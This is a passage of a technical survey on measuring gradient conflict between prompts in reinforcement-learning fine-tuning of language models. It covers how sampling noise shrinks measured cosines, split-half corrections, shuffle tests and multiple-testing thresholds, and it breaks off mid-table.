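### Scoring without a validation set

LearnAlign scores a pair of prompts by multiplying the cosine between their gradients by p(1 − p) for each prompt, where p is the prompt's measured success rate. It then averages each prompt's scores over all pairs that include it and keeps the prompts with the highest averages. Li and colleagues use p(1 − p) in place of the gradient's length because measured gradients get shorter as responses get longer, which biases the plain inner product towards prompts with short responses.

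They selected 1,000 problems from GSM8K's training set of about 7,500 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It scored 77.5% on the test set, compared with 77.0% after training on all the problems and 75.6% after training on a random 1,000. Without the p(1 − p) factor, the score was also 75.6%, so the cosine alone gave no benefit over random selection at this size. With 2,000 problems, the cosine alone scored 76.7%, compared with 75.5% for random selection. The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so none of these comparisons is conclusive on its own.

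The factor is largest at p = 0.5, which is also the value that coin-flip rewards give a prompt. This probably explains why nearly half of LearnAlign's selected problems were corrupted by step 100 in Yang and colleagues' test.

In the two-prompt example, LearnAlign's score equals the agreement score because each gradient's length is p(1 − p). When A starts at 0.5 and B at 0.1, only B's score is negative, so LearnAlign would keep A and drop B. Of the two prompts, only B loses from a joint step, falling from 0.1 to about 0.095. Dropping B protects the average, but training on A alone would lower B further, to about 0.087.

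### Finding useful prompts and finding harmful ones

Successful selection shows that gradient scores contain information about which prompts are worth training on. It isn't evidence that the scores can identify prompts that make the model worse, because a method can do well by preferring helpful prompts to irrelevant ones, even if no prompt is harmful.

The coin-flip test is an example of this. A corrupted problem has an expected gradient of zero, so it wastes a place in the batch and adds noise, but on average it doesn't push the model in a harmful direction. Yang and colleagues note that the gradients of misjudged problems are often nearly perpendicular to the validation gradient. GradAlign therefore had to distinguish positive cosines from cosines near zero, whereas detecting conflict requires distinguishing negative cosines from zero.

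In the Countdown test, the method had to identify problems of the same kind as the validation problems. CROPI's selections were also largely similar to its validation problems. With GSM8K as the validation set, 71 of its 100 highest-scoring problems came from GSM8K at the start, and 99 did after 800 steps. Problems from other sources may have scored lower simply because they were less relevant.

The validation gradient is also an average, which can hide harm to individual problems. If A and B are both validation problems that start at 0.5, a training prompt with the same gradient as A has a cosine of about 0.45 with their average, so it would rank well. Its cosine with B is −0.6, so training on it would make B worse. Detecting this requires comparing the prompt with each validation problem separately, and those cosines are noisier than the cosine with the average.

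Zhu and colleagues found negative cosines among CROPI's 100 lowest-scoring problems, but they didn't train on those problems to see whether validation accuracy would fall. That experiment would test whether the scores measure harm, particularly if it also included a group of problems with cosines near zero. If they do, accuracy should fall more after training on the negative group than on the near-zero group.

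*Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (2025) tests a model on the same mathematics problems before and after supervised fine-tuning, and separates the problems it learned to solve from those it could no longer solve. The paper then calculates each training example's influence on both groups. An example with a harmful score for the second group may have caused the model to lose the ability to solve those problems. To confirm this, a researcher would have to retrain the model without that example and check whether it could still solve them.

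## What does random sampling of responses do to a measured conflict?

In reinforcement learning, a prompt's gradient changes with each new sample of responses, even if the model hasn't changed. This sampling noise usually makes conflict look much weaker than it is. Two prompts whose gradients have a true cosine of −0.6 can have a measured cosine of about −0.02, which most researchers would take to mean no conflict.

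### Where the noise comes from

Each sampled response y to prompt x contributes the vector

(r − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

where r is the reward and b is the baseline. The estimated gradient is the average of this vector over n responses, and n is often only 8 or 16. Supervised fine-tuning has no noise of this kind, because each prompt has one fixed response.

A reward of 0 or 1 carries little information about a response that may have thousands of tokens. It multiplies every token's gradient by the same number, so if a correct solution contains a long digression, the update makes the digression more likely too. These accidental effects cancel out over many responses, but mostly remain when there are only eight.

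Longer responses can add more noise, and Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derive a limit on how much. Given the text before it, a token's log-probability gradient averages zero over the tokens the model might have drawn. The gradients of different tokens are therefore uncorrelated, and their mean squared lengths add up, as the steps of a random walk do. Suppose each token's gradient has a mean squared length of at most C and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The variance of the estimate from one response of H tokens is then at most CH. The noise scale ν is this variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient g, so

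ν ≤ CH/|g|² − 1

This is only an upper limit, and it rises in proportion to response length only if the true gradient stays equally long.

Reinforcement learning has noisier gradients than supervised fine-tuning in practice. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The ratio of the average gradient's squared length to the variance around that average was lower for GRPO throughout training. They attribute this to the single reward per response and to GRPO's clipping and normalisation. But the variance also includes differences between the examples in a batch, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from sampling responses.

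### How success probability sets the strength of the signal

A prompt's true gradient is longest, other things being equal, when the model solves it about half the time. The distance D between the average log-probability gradients of correct and incorrect responses, ∇p/p and −∇p/(1 − p), is |∇p|/(p(1 − p)), which gives

|∇p| = p(1 − p) D

The noise falls more slowly than this as p approaches 0 or 1. The standard deviation of a binary reward is √(p(1 − p)), the quantity that Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, use to decide which prompts to train on most often. Suppose the baseline is p and the log-probability gradients of correct and incorrect responses have the same mean squared length, S². The noise scale is then

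ν = S² / (D² p(1 − p)) − 1

If a prompt with p = 0.5 has a noise scale ν of 500, a prompt with the same S and D has a noise scale of about 2,600 at p = 0.05 and about 12,700 at p = 0.01. The formula is symmetric in p and 1 − p, so a prompt that the model almost always solves is as noisy as one it almost never solves.

GRPO adds a further difficulty because its gradient is zero when every response in a group gets the same reward. Xu and Ding give the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of responses and p is the probability that a response is correct. They also show that getting at least one correct and one incorrect response takes 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses on average.

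| Success probability | Zero gradient, 8 responses | Zero gradient, 16 responses | Zero gradient, 128 responses | Average responses needed for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | almost never | 3 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | almost never | 10 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 28% | 100 |

The cosine between a zero vector and any other vector is undefined. Wei and colleagues count it as 0, while other researchers might drop the prompt. Both choices are a problem for studying lost abilities, because performance can fall furthest on prompts that the model nearly always solves, and these are among the most likely to have a zero gradient. A prompt's zero gradient also doesn't indicate whether training on other prompts will make the model worse at it.

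Xu and Ding list GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation as another source of noise, since a small group gives a poor estimate of that deviation. This noise affects only the length of a single group's gradient, so it leaves the cosine unchanged.

### Noise within a prompt and differences between prompts

Gradients in a batch vary for two reasons. Responses to the same prompt give different gradients, and different prompts have different true gradients. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, separate the two. If a batch has B responses in total, with m responses to each of B/m prompts, the covariance of its average gradient is

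Cov(ĝ) = Σ_w/B + (m/B) Σ_b

Σ_w is the covariance between responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, and Σ_b is the covariance between the prompts' true gradients.

Both terms are noise to a trainer who wants the average gradient over all prompts, but to a researcher measuring conflict only the first is noise, because the second describes how the prompts' gradients differ. Choi and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of responses and a fixed baseline, the average gradient is least noisy with one response to each prompt. The researcher instead needs several responses to each prompt, because a single response gives the worst possible estimate of that prompt's own gradient and GRPO can't calculate an advantage from it.

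Choi and colleagues tested the formula on a 7-billion-parameter model by comparing one response per prompt with eight, keeping the total number of responses and the baselines the same. Eight responses per prompt gave a higher variance at every training step, and the gap was wider when the prompts came from several domains than when they were all mathematics. The first term of the formula is the same in both conditions, so the gap should come from Σ_b. This suggests that gradients differ more across domains than within mathematics. That difference isn't evidence of conflict, because orthogonal gradients also differ, as do parallel gradients of different lengths. Choi and colleagues approximated the variance using Adam's running averages.

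### Why noise shrinks the cosine

Write the estimated gradient for prompt A as ĝ_A = g_A + e_A, where e_A is the sampling error, and do the same for B. The errors average zero. With n independent responses, the mean squared length of e_A is ν_A|g_A|²/n. The inner product of the two estimates is

⟨ĝ_A, ĝ_B⟩ = ⟨g_A, g_B⟩ + ⟨g_A, e_B⟩ + ⟨e_A, g_B⟩ + ⟨e_A, e_B⟩

The last three terms average zero, because the two prompts' errors are independent of each other. The measured inner product is therefore correct on average. The measured lengths are not, because the error makes each estimate longer:

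E|ĝ_A|² = |g_A|² (1 + ν_A/n)

Dividing the inner product by both lengths gives

measured cosine ≈ true cosine / √( (1 + ν_A/n)(1 + ν_B/n) )

The approximation assumes that the length of each gradient estimate stays close to its typical value, so it is least reliable for small samples. It also treats responses as independent, although those in a GRPO group share a baseline. Wei and colleagues handle this by treating each group as one unit when they define the noise scale.

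The table shows how sampling affects the measured cosine when the true cosine is −0.6 and ν is 500 for both prompts. In the last column, one of the two gradients is exact.

| Responses per prompt | Both gradients estimated | One gradient estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| 16 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| 128 | −0.12 | −0.27 |
| 512 | −0.30 | −0.43 |
| 2,000 | −0.48 | −0.54 |

When the noise scale ν is 500, a gradient estimated from 16 responses is typically 5.7 times as long as the true one, and nearly all of that length is noise. The measured cosine reaches half its true value only when the number of responses per prompt equals ν, which for 1,000 prompts means sampling half a million responses.

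Shrinkage can also create false patterns. Suppose every pair of prompts has a true cosine of −0.6 and a researcher samples 128 responses to each prompt. With the noise scales above, the measured cosine will average about −0.12 for pairs with p = 0.5 and about −0.03 for pairs with p = 0.05. The researcher could conclude that prompts of medium difficulty conflict most, when the only difference is how noisy their gradients are. Similarly, if training raises a prompt's success probability from 0.05 to 0.5, its measured conflicts grow even if the true cosines stay constant.

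A measurement of the noise scale has the opposite bias if it ignores the extra length. For example, *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) measures each prompt's signal as the squared length of the average gradient over eight responses, divided by the variance between the gradients. It takes these gradients with respect to the model's raw scores instead of its parameters, but the arithmetic is the same. Eight independent gradients with no signal would still give a ratio of about 1/8, so a prompt with an infinite noise scale would appear to have one of about 8.

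### A test of the formula in control tasks

Wei and colleagues derived the version of the formula in which only one gradient is noisy. They wanted to know when GRPO works better than PPO, whose second network makes the gradient less noisy but can also bias its direction. For a batch of B responses, their cosine model is

expected cosine with the true gradient ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the cosine between the method's average gradient and the true one. More responses remove the noise but can't raise the result above c. The formula for two prompts has the same form, with the prompts' true cosine in place of c and a second factor for the second noisy gradient.

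They tested the model on two simulated control tasks with networks small enough to measure the true gradient almost exactly. In Pendulum, the learner balances a pole, and in HalfCheetah it makes a jointed figure run. They computed the reference gradient from about two million attempts, estimated c and ν from large batches, and predicted the cosines for six smaller batch sizes. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In Pendulum it rose to 0.047 for batches of 16, which fits the warning about small samples.

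The noise scale of GRPO's gradient grew with the number of actions in an attempt, which corresponds to the number of tokens in a response.

| Actions per attempt | Pendulum | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 144 |
| 25 | 447 | 1,949 |
| 200 | 533 | 4,032 |

When the number of actions rose eightfold, from 25 to 200, the noise scale only doubled in HalfCheetah and barely changed in Pendulum. One reason is that the true gradient also grew, with its squared length rising more than fivefold in Pendulum over the same range.

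A noise scale of 500 is therefore plausible for an illustration, but these figures don't carry over directly to single prompts in a language model. Wei and colleagues divide by the squared length of a gradient averaged over 256 starting positions. When the positions' gradients point in different directions, this average is shorter than a typical individual gradient, so the noise scale for a single position would tend to be lower. However, a language model's responses are often much longer than 200 tokens, which may raise the noise scale. The researchers found that GRPO needed larger batches to catch up with PPO on long computer tasks than on short mathematics problems. This is consistent with more noise on the longer tasks, but the two settings differed in many other ways.

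### Diversity and agreement scores

Noise pulls gradient diversity towards 1, the value for orthogonal gradients. It adds the same amount, on average, to the sum of squared lengths and to the squared length of the sum, because independent errors don't cancel or reinforce one another. If all prompts have the same noise scale and the true diversity is Δ, the measured diversity is about

(1 + ν/n) / (1/Δ + ν/n)

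As ν/n grows, this approaches 1 whatever the value of Δ. The table uses ν = 500 again.

| Batch | True diversity | Measured, 128 responses | Measured, 16 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, every cosine 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 2 prompts, cosine −0.6 | 2.5 | 1.14 | 1.02 |

With 16 responses per prompt, a batch whose gradients reinforce each other and a pair of prompts whose gradients strongly conflict have almost the same measured diversity. A diversity near 1 is therefore weak evidence that prompts are independent, unless the researcher knows how noisy the gradients are.

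Noise causes a more serious problem for the agreement score because it can change the score's sign. The average gradient over all prompts includes the prompt's own estimate, and the inner product of that estimate with itself is too large. With N prompts, this adds ν|g|²/(nN) to the score. In the earlier two-prompt example, B had an agreement score of −0.0027 when it started at 0.1, which correctly indicated that a joint step would harm it. With ν = 500 and 16 responses, the measured score would average about +0.124. Even a noise scale of 11 would make it positive. The bias shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and it disappears if the two gradients are estimated from separate responses.

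### How much cosines vary when there is no signal

Shrinkage describes the average measurement, but single measurements scatter around that average. Suppose the estimated gradients of two prompts are pure noise. Their cosine averages zero, and its typical size is about 1/√d, where d is the effective dimension of the noise. If the noise has equal variance in d perpendicular directions and none in any other, the effective dimension is d. In general, if λ_i is the variance in direction i and both prompts have the same noise covariance,

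d = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

A 7-billion-parameter model could in principle have an effective dimension of 7 billion, which would make the cosine between two noise vectors about 0.00001. But a few directions may account for much of the variance. For example, responses to the same prompt may differ mainly in length and in which of two methods they use. If 50 directions each account for 1% of the variance, and the other half is spread thinly over millions more, the effective dimension is only about 200. Noise alone would then produce cosines of about ±0.07, large enough to hide the average reading of −0.02 in the example with 16 responses.

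Noise could also explain the spread of the cosines that Ge and colleagues measured late in GRPO training. Their standard deviation was about 0.13, which pure noise with an effective dimension of about 60 would also produce. The effective dimension could fall during training if the model's responses became more alike, so that their gradients varied in fewer directions. The spread alone therefore doesn't establish whether the prompts had begun to affect each other.

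### How repeatable are the cosines in language models?

Yang and colleagues tested how much GradAlign's scores depend on which responses the model samples. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model, a set of training problems and a validation set from a mathematics competition. They calculated the cosine similarity between each training problem's gradient and the validation gradient twice, with different random seeds, and correlated the two sets of scores.

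| Responses per problem | Correlation between repeated scores |
|---|---|
| 32 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.49 |
| 512 | 0.79 |

If the true cosine scores were centred on zero and everything followed a normal distribution, a problem's score would have different signs in the two runs 40% of the time with 32 responses and 21% with 512. The signs would differ less often if most of the true scores were clearly positive. Scores for pairs of individual prompts should be even less repeatable, because neither gradient in the pair is averaged over many problems, as the validation gradient is.

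Yang and colleagues argue that a correlation of 0.49 is good enough to rank problems, and GradAlign beat random selection with 16 responses per problem, fewer than the smallest number in this test. Detecting conflict is harder because it requires the correct sign for each prompt.

In a related experiment with GPT-2, *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) splits the sampled responses into halves and compares the average gradients of the halves. With 256 responses, the agreement looked no different from noise. It rose above the noise level as the number of responses increased towards 2,048, which is what the formula predicts for a weak but real signal.

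### Similarity between responses to one prompt

The noise scale also determines how similar the gradients from two responses to the same prompt should be. Both estimate the same true gradient, so their true cosine is 1, and the formula gives an average measured cosine of about 1/(1 + ν), or 0.002 for ν = 500.

In *BPPO*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of similarity in a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and calculated a gradient for each response, keeping only its 10 to 100,000 largest entries. They then divided the cosine for pairs of responses to the same prompt by the average cosine for pairs from different prompts. This ratio was high when both responses were correct or both were incorrect, and low and negative when only one was correct. The pattern held at three sampling temperatures, which control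 how varied the responses are.

The high ratios do not imply a low noise scale. If the average cosine between different prompts is 0.0001, a same-prompt cosine of only 0.002 gives a ratio of 20. Keeping only the largest entries can also change the cosines.

The negative ratio also does not show that a prompt conflicts with itself. The average inner product between the log-probability gradients of a correct and an incorrect response is −|∇p|²/(p(1 − p)), which is negative for every prompt with a non-zero gradient. GRPO multiplies the incorrect response's gradient by a negative advantage, which reverses it, so on average both responses push the success probability p up.

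Zhao and colleagues used the similarities to justify training on only the shortest correct and shortest incorrect response to each prompt. With groups of 16, this scored 76.5% on GSM8K, while ordinary GRPO scored 76.6%. They filled the rest of each batch with pairs from other prompts, so the result fits Choi and colleagues' formula, in which using more prompts and fewer responses per prompt makes the average gradient less noisy. The result doesn't mean that two responses are enough to measure one prompt's gradient.

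### How noisy are whole training batches?

*When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports gradient lengths from training a 30-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, using GRPO with eight responses per prompt and batches of 64 to 4,096 prompts. If a batch gradient is pure noise, its length is proportional to one over the square root of the batch size, a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. Between 64 and 1,024 prompts, the measured slope was −0.468. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the length by 0.823, compared with 0.707 for pure noise, so by that point the true gradient made up a noticeable part of the total.

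Under the length formula, a ratio of 0.823 implies that the noise scale ν is roughly 1.8 times the size of a 2,048-prompt batch, or about 30,000 responses. With that noise scale, the slope between 64 and 1,024 prompts should be about −0.46, close to the measured value. For a batch of 128 prompts with eight responses each, the cosine between the batch gradient and the true average gradient would be about 0.18. These estimates are for the whole batch, so they count differences between prompts as noise.

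The formula doesn't fit their PPO experiments as well. The last doubling multiplied the length by 0.905, which would imply a slope of about −0.3 for the smaller batches, but the measured slope was −0.471. Runs with different batch sizes also had different learning rates and followed different paths, so their true gradients may have differed in length.

Another comparison by Li and colleagues suggests that most of the noise came from sampling responses rather than from differences between prompts. They kept the total number of responses fixed and compared eight responses per prompt with 16 responses to half as many prompts. In Choi and colleagues' formula, halving the number of prompts in this way doubles the contribution of Σ_b. If a typical prompt had a noise scale of 16, and noise dominated the batch gradient, this would make the gradient about 15% longer. Li and colleagues found similar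 lengths in both arrangements. This suggests that individual prompts have noise scales well above 16, and that any cosine calculated from a single group of eight or 16 responses is heavily shrunk towards zero.

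## How can real conflict be told apart from sampling noise?

A researcher can tell real conflict from sampling noise by sampling two independent sets of responses to the same prompt and calculating a gradient from each. The two gradients have unrelated sampling errors, so if they agree on average, the agreement comes from the true gradient. The size of that agreement shows how much of a gradient's measured length comes from the true gradient rather than noise.

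### Splitting the responses into halves

For two prompts, A and B, the procedure has four steps:

1. Sample n responses to each prompt and split each set at random into two halves.
2. Calculate a gradient from each half, using only that half's rewards for the baseline. Call the results ĝ_A1, ĝ_A2, ĝ_B1 and ĝ_B2.
3. Average each prompt's two gradients to get ĝ_A and ĝ_B, and take their inner product.
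4. Take the inner product between the two halves for each prompt, and divide:

corrected cosine = ⟨ĝ_A, ĝ_B⟩ / √( ⟨ĝ_A1, ĝ_A2⟩ ⟨ĝ_B1, ĝ_B2⟩ )

The division works because of what happens to the errors. If ĝ_A1 = g_A + e₁ and ĝ_A2 = g_A + e₂, then

⟨ĝ_A1, ĝ_A2⟩ = |g_A|² + ⟨g_A, e₁⟩ + ⟨g_A, e₂⟩ + ⟨e₁, e₂⟩

The last three terms average to zero, leaving the squared length of the true gradient. The squared length of ĝ_A also includes the squared length of its error, which does not average to zero.

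The earlier example has a true cosine of −0.6, a noise scale ν of 500 and 128 responses to each prompt, which give an ordinary cosine of about −0.12. If both true gradients have length 1, the inner product between the two prompts' gradient estimates averages −0.6 and the inner products between halves average 1, so the corrected cosine is about −0.6.

The correction affects only the estimated strength of the conflict. To find out whether two prompts conflict at all, a researcher can test the sign of the uncorrected inner product, because the inner product is already correct on average.

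Averaging over many random splits makes the length estimates more precise, but 100 splits of the same responses are not 100 independent measurements. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) makes the same point about the 64 overlapping groups it forms per task from one pool of attempts.

### When the correction fails

The estimate of squared length is correct on average, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the noise is spread evenly over 200 perpendicular directions that include the true gradients. With 128 responses, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.62 around the true value of 1, so about 5% of estimates are negative and have no real square root. With 16 responses, the standard error is about 4.5 and 41% are negative. Small positive estimates can put the estimated cosine outside the range −1 to 1. For example, if the estimated squared length is 0.04 for A and 1 for B, an inner product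 of −0.6 gives a cosine of −3.

In *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026) study how to choose the GRPO group size that gives the least noisy training gradient, a closely related problem. The calculation divides by an estimate of how much the true gradients differ between prompts. Subtracting the noise from that estimate removes its bias, but as the true difference shrinks, the chance of a zero or negative result can approach one half. They prove that when the signal is weak, dividing by the corrected estimate leads to worse choices than dividing by the biased one. Their method also takes the estimate's standard error into account.

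The safest result to report for each pair of prompts is the inner product of their gradients, with its standard error. The corrected cosine is worth adding only if both length estimates are several standard errors above zero. This rule mostly keeps prompts that the model solves about half the time, so it excludes many of the nearly solved prompts on which a loss of ability would be easiest to see. Dividing the average inner product over many pairs by the average squared gradient length over the prompts is much more stable, but it gives only one figure for the whole group.

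### Comparing a prompt with an average that includes it

The agreement score has a different bias, which comes from including the prompt's own estimate in the average. With N prompts, the estimated score is

â(x) = (1/N) ( |ĝ_x|² + Σ_{x′≠x} ⟨ĝ_x, ĝ_x′⟩ )

The sum over other prompts is correct on average, but the first term averages |g_x|²(1 + ν/n) instead of |g_x|², which raises the score by ν|g_x|²/(nN).

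This can matter even with many prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts have gradients of length 1, and one prompt's gradient has a cosine of −0.02 with each of the other 999. That prompt's true agreement score is (1 − 19.98)/1,000, or about −0.019. With ν = 500 and 16 responses per prompt, the first term averages 32.25 instead of 1, so the measured score averages +0.012 and the prompt appears to agree with a training set it conflicts with.

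Leaving the prompt out of the average fixes the problem. The remaining sum, divided by N, is about −0.020 and measures how training on the other prompts would affect this one. The full agreement score is this value plus the inner product between the prompt's two halves, also divided by N.

### Rewards that enter their own baseline

GRPO's baseline includes each response's own reward, which scales a prompt's gradient by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size, but leaves cosines unchanged. The inner product between two prompts' gradients is scaled by the square of this factor, to 0.77 of its true value for groups of eight and 0.25 for groups of two. A researcher comparing half-groups of eight responses with full groups of 16 should therefore use the mean reward of the other G − 1 responses as the baseline, so that group size doesn't affect gradient lengths.

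Zhou and colleagues show that the gradient with this leave-one-out baseline is the average, over all pairs of responses to the prompt, of

½ (r_i − r_j) ( ∇ log π(y_i | x) − ∇ log π(y_j | x) )

This kind of average is a U-statistic, and it is unbiased because it never pairs a response with itself. When rewards are 0 or 1, only pairs with one correct and one incorrect response contribute.

Other baselines can change the gradient's direction. Choi and colleagues predict the baseline from the model's internal activity while it writes a response. If this prediction were higher for longer responses, using it to score the same response would push every prompt's gradient towards shorter responses, and the gradients of unrelated prompts would seem to agree. They avoid this by sampling two responses to each prompt and predicting each response's baseline from the model's activity while it writes the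 other.

### What a measurement looks like with no signal

The simplest way to see what noise alone produces is to shuffle the rewards among a prompt's responses and recalculate its gradient. The responses and the number of correct ones stay the same, but the rewards no longer depend on what the model wrote, so the expected gradient is zero. Doing this repeatedly for both prompts gives a range of inner products between their gradients, which can be compared with the inner product under the original rewards. This method requires no new responses, and little computation if the researcher has stored a projected gradient for each response.

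Shuffling is more reliable than calculating the range from theory, because the calculation requires knowing the noise's effective dimension. *SALT* (2026) reports that gradients from individual responses stay concentrated in a low-dimensional subspace throughout GRPO training, and that larger groups do not add proportionally more independent signals. Noise could therefore produce much larger cosines than the number of parameters suggests.

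Shuffling removes the true gradients as well as any conflict between them, so the range it produces is slightly too narrow for testing whether two real gradients are orthogonal. In the example with 128 responses, inner products would have a spread of about 0.28 after shuffling, compared with about 0.34 for orthogonal gradients of length 1. Prompts with few successes also allow few different shuffles. If two prompts each have one correct response out of eight, there are only 64 combinations, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/64.

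Comparing repeated gradient estimates for the same prompt shows the largest cosine to expect at that noise level. In the same example, two independent estimates of A's gradient, each from 128 responses, have an average cosine of about 0.20. A measured cosine of −0.12 between A and B is 60% of that in magnitude, which again suggests a true cosine of −0.6.

If repeated estimates of one prompt's gradient don't agree, comparing them with another prompt's gradient is pointless. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* gives an example from a model that turns random noise into text over several steps. With the standard policy-gradient estimator, estimates from two halves of the responses agreed no more than in a control with an expected gradient of zero, even with 2,048 responses.

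### What a share of negative cosines can show

When there is no signal and the two gradients have independent errors, about half of the cosines between them are negative. A large number of negative cosines is therefore not enough by itself to show conflict.

In *CORD*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained language models as agents using both reinforcement learning and distillation. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning to use a simulated online shop, they compared the two objectives' gradients on 2,741 small batches and found a negative cosine in 1,322, or 48.2%. They present this as evidence that conflict occurs during training. But if each cosine were equally likely to be negative or positive, the number of negatives would fall between 1,319 and 1,422 about 95% of the time, so noise alone could produce this count. Real conflict in about half of the batches and real agreement in the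 rest could produce it just as well.

The comparison with coin flips is rough. Yu and colleagues calculated both gradients from the same responses, so the gradients' errors are correlated and could push the share of negative batches above or below one half even with no signal. Batches from one training run are also not fully independent. A better test would sample new responses to the same tasks and check whether the same batches are negative again.

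Yu and colleagues also tested whether removing the conflict helps. When the cosine was negative, their method removed the part of the distillation gradient that opposed the reinforcement-learning gradient. On the shopping task, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 55.8% to 59.4%. But a version that also removed the part that agreed with the reinforcement-learning gradient reached 62.7%. With five times as much weight on distillation, the success rate was 56.8% without the method, 61.9% when it removed only the opposing part, and 61.3% when it removed both parts. So the gains don't establish that conflict was the problem, especially since each result comes from one training run.

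### Testing thousands of pairs

A table of 1,000 prompts has 499,500 pairs. If a researcher flags every pair whose inner product falls in the lowest 5% of its no-signal range, about 25,000 pairs will qualify by chance.

The strictest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. A pair then counts as conflicting only if noise alone would produce its result with a probability below one in ten million, which requires an inner product about 5.2 standard errors below zero. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It ranks the pairs from least to most probable under pure noise, divides the 5% by the number of pairs not yet tested, and stops at the first pair whose probability exceeds that threshold. Yu and colleagues applied Holm's method to 27 comparisons of task performance. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false results among the flagged pairs, which suits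 a search for candidates.

The pairs are also not independent, because each prompt's gradient appears in 999 of them. One unlucky sample can make a prompt seem to conflict with a large part of the training set. To account for this, the researcher can shuffle the rewards of all the prompts, recalculate the whole table and record its most negative cosine. After about 1,000 repetitions, the 5th percentile of these minimums is a threshold for the real table.

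Running fewer tests is often better. Comparing each prompt once with the average of the others takes 1,000 tests, which lowers the requirement from 5.2 standard errors to about 3.9. Another approach is to choose the most negative pairs from one set of responses and test only those on new responses. The new responses are essential because the most negative pairs in any table rank that low partly by chance.

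### More prompts or more responses?

For a fixed number of responses, the best training gradient comes from many prompts with a few responses each. Gong and colleagues give the expected squared error of the average gradient for B prompts with G responses each:

error = c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1))

Here c₁ measures how much the true gradients differ between prompts, c₂ is the noise from one response when the baseline is the true success probability, and c₃ reflects the extra noise from estimating the baseline within the group. The best group size is 1 + √(c₃/c₁). Choi and colleagues found that one response per prompt is best, but they assumed that the baseline comes from outside the group, which removes the c₃ term.

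Gong and colleagues estimated the ratios after 150 training steps, using 3,200 responses to each of 3,200 prompts. For the last dataset, they used 640 responses to each of 640 prompts. The table gives the best group sizes and the ratio c₂/c₁ that their figures imply.

| Problems | Best group size for training | c₂/c₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 4 | 7 |
| Decimal arithmetic | 6 | 28 |
| Prime factorisation | 7 | 45 |
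| GSM8K | 18 | 316 |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 24 | 545 |

The last column also gives an upper limit on a typical prompt's noise scale, because c₁ can't exceed the average squared length of the prompts' gradients. Its values support the assumption that noise scales of several hundred are realistic for mathematics problems. The figures cover only the last four of the models' 28 blocks of layers, and individual prompts can be much noisier than the average.

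On GSM8K, a researcher with 12,800 responses could sample 18 for each of about 711 prompts, which is best for training, or 316 for each of about 40. The 40 prompts form only 780 pairs, but their measured cosines would be at least half their true size. For training, the average gradient over the 40 prompts would have about 1.8 times the squared error of the average over the 711. Using more prompts with fewer responses each is also better for estimating the average inner product over all pairs, because errors in individual pairs largely cancel out.

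Some trainers allocate responses in two stages. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) first sample a few responses to each prompt, then generate the rest only for prompts with success rates between 12.5% and 75%. This matched GRPO's best accuracy with up to 1.9 times fewer responses. The filter would be poorly suited to studying lost abilities, because it removes the prompts that the model usually solves. Kim and colleagues also train on the first-stage responses. Gong and colleagues instead sample new ones so that their choice of group size doesn't depend on the same data as the gradient, and a researcher measuring conflict should also use new responses.

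### Planning with the noise scale

A small trial can show how many responses a measurement needs. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, describe an estimator from McCandlish and colleagues (2018) that uses gradients from batches of two sizes. Applied to the responses to one prompt, it starts from the fact that a gradient averaged over n responses has an expected squared length of |g|² + V/n, where V is the variance from one response. If L_s and L_b are the average squared lengths for small groups of s responses and large groups of b, then

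V ≈ (L_s − L_b) / (1/s − 1/b)

|g|² ≈ (b L_b − s L_s) / (b − s)

Dividing V by |g|² gives the noise scale. Suppose a researcher samples 512 responses and divides them into 64 groups of eight. If the squared length of the gradient averages 6.35 across the groups and is 0.1977 for the full set, V is about 50, |g|² is about 0.1 and the noise scale is about 500.

To reduce the variance, Merrill and colleagues average both quantities over 4,096 batches before dividing. Some of their single estimates of |g|² were negative. They found that the noise scale greatly underestimated how large a batch is useful in pretraining. That is a reason not to use it to set batch sizes, but it can still serve as a measure of noise.

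The baseline should come from separate responses, as in Choi and colleagues' variance test, which used eight extra responses per prompt. If each group supplies its own baseline, the c₃ term makes small groups noisier than the estimator assumes. If c₃ equaled c₂, the noise scale in this example would be about 670 instead of 500.

The researcher also needs the effective dimension d, which follows from the spread of cosines after shuffling, about 1/√d. If both prompts have noise scale ν and the noise is spread evenly over d directions that include both gradients, the standard error of a corrected cosine is roughly

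√( (ν²/n² + 2ν/n) / d )

This ignores errors in the length estimates. The table shows how many responses per prompt would put a true cosine exactly at the detection threshold, with ν = 500 and d = 200.

| True cosine | One pair chosen in advance (2 standard errors) | All pairs of 1,000 prompts (5.2 standard errors) |
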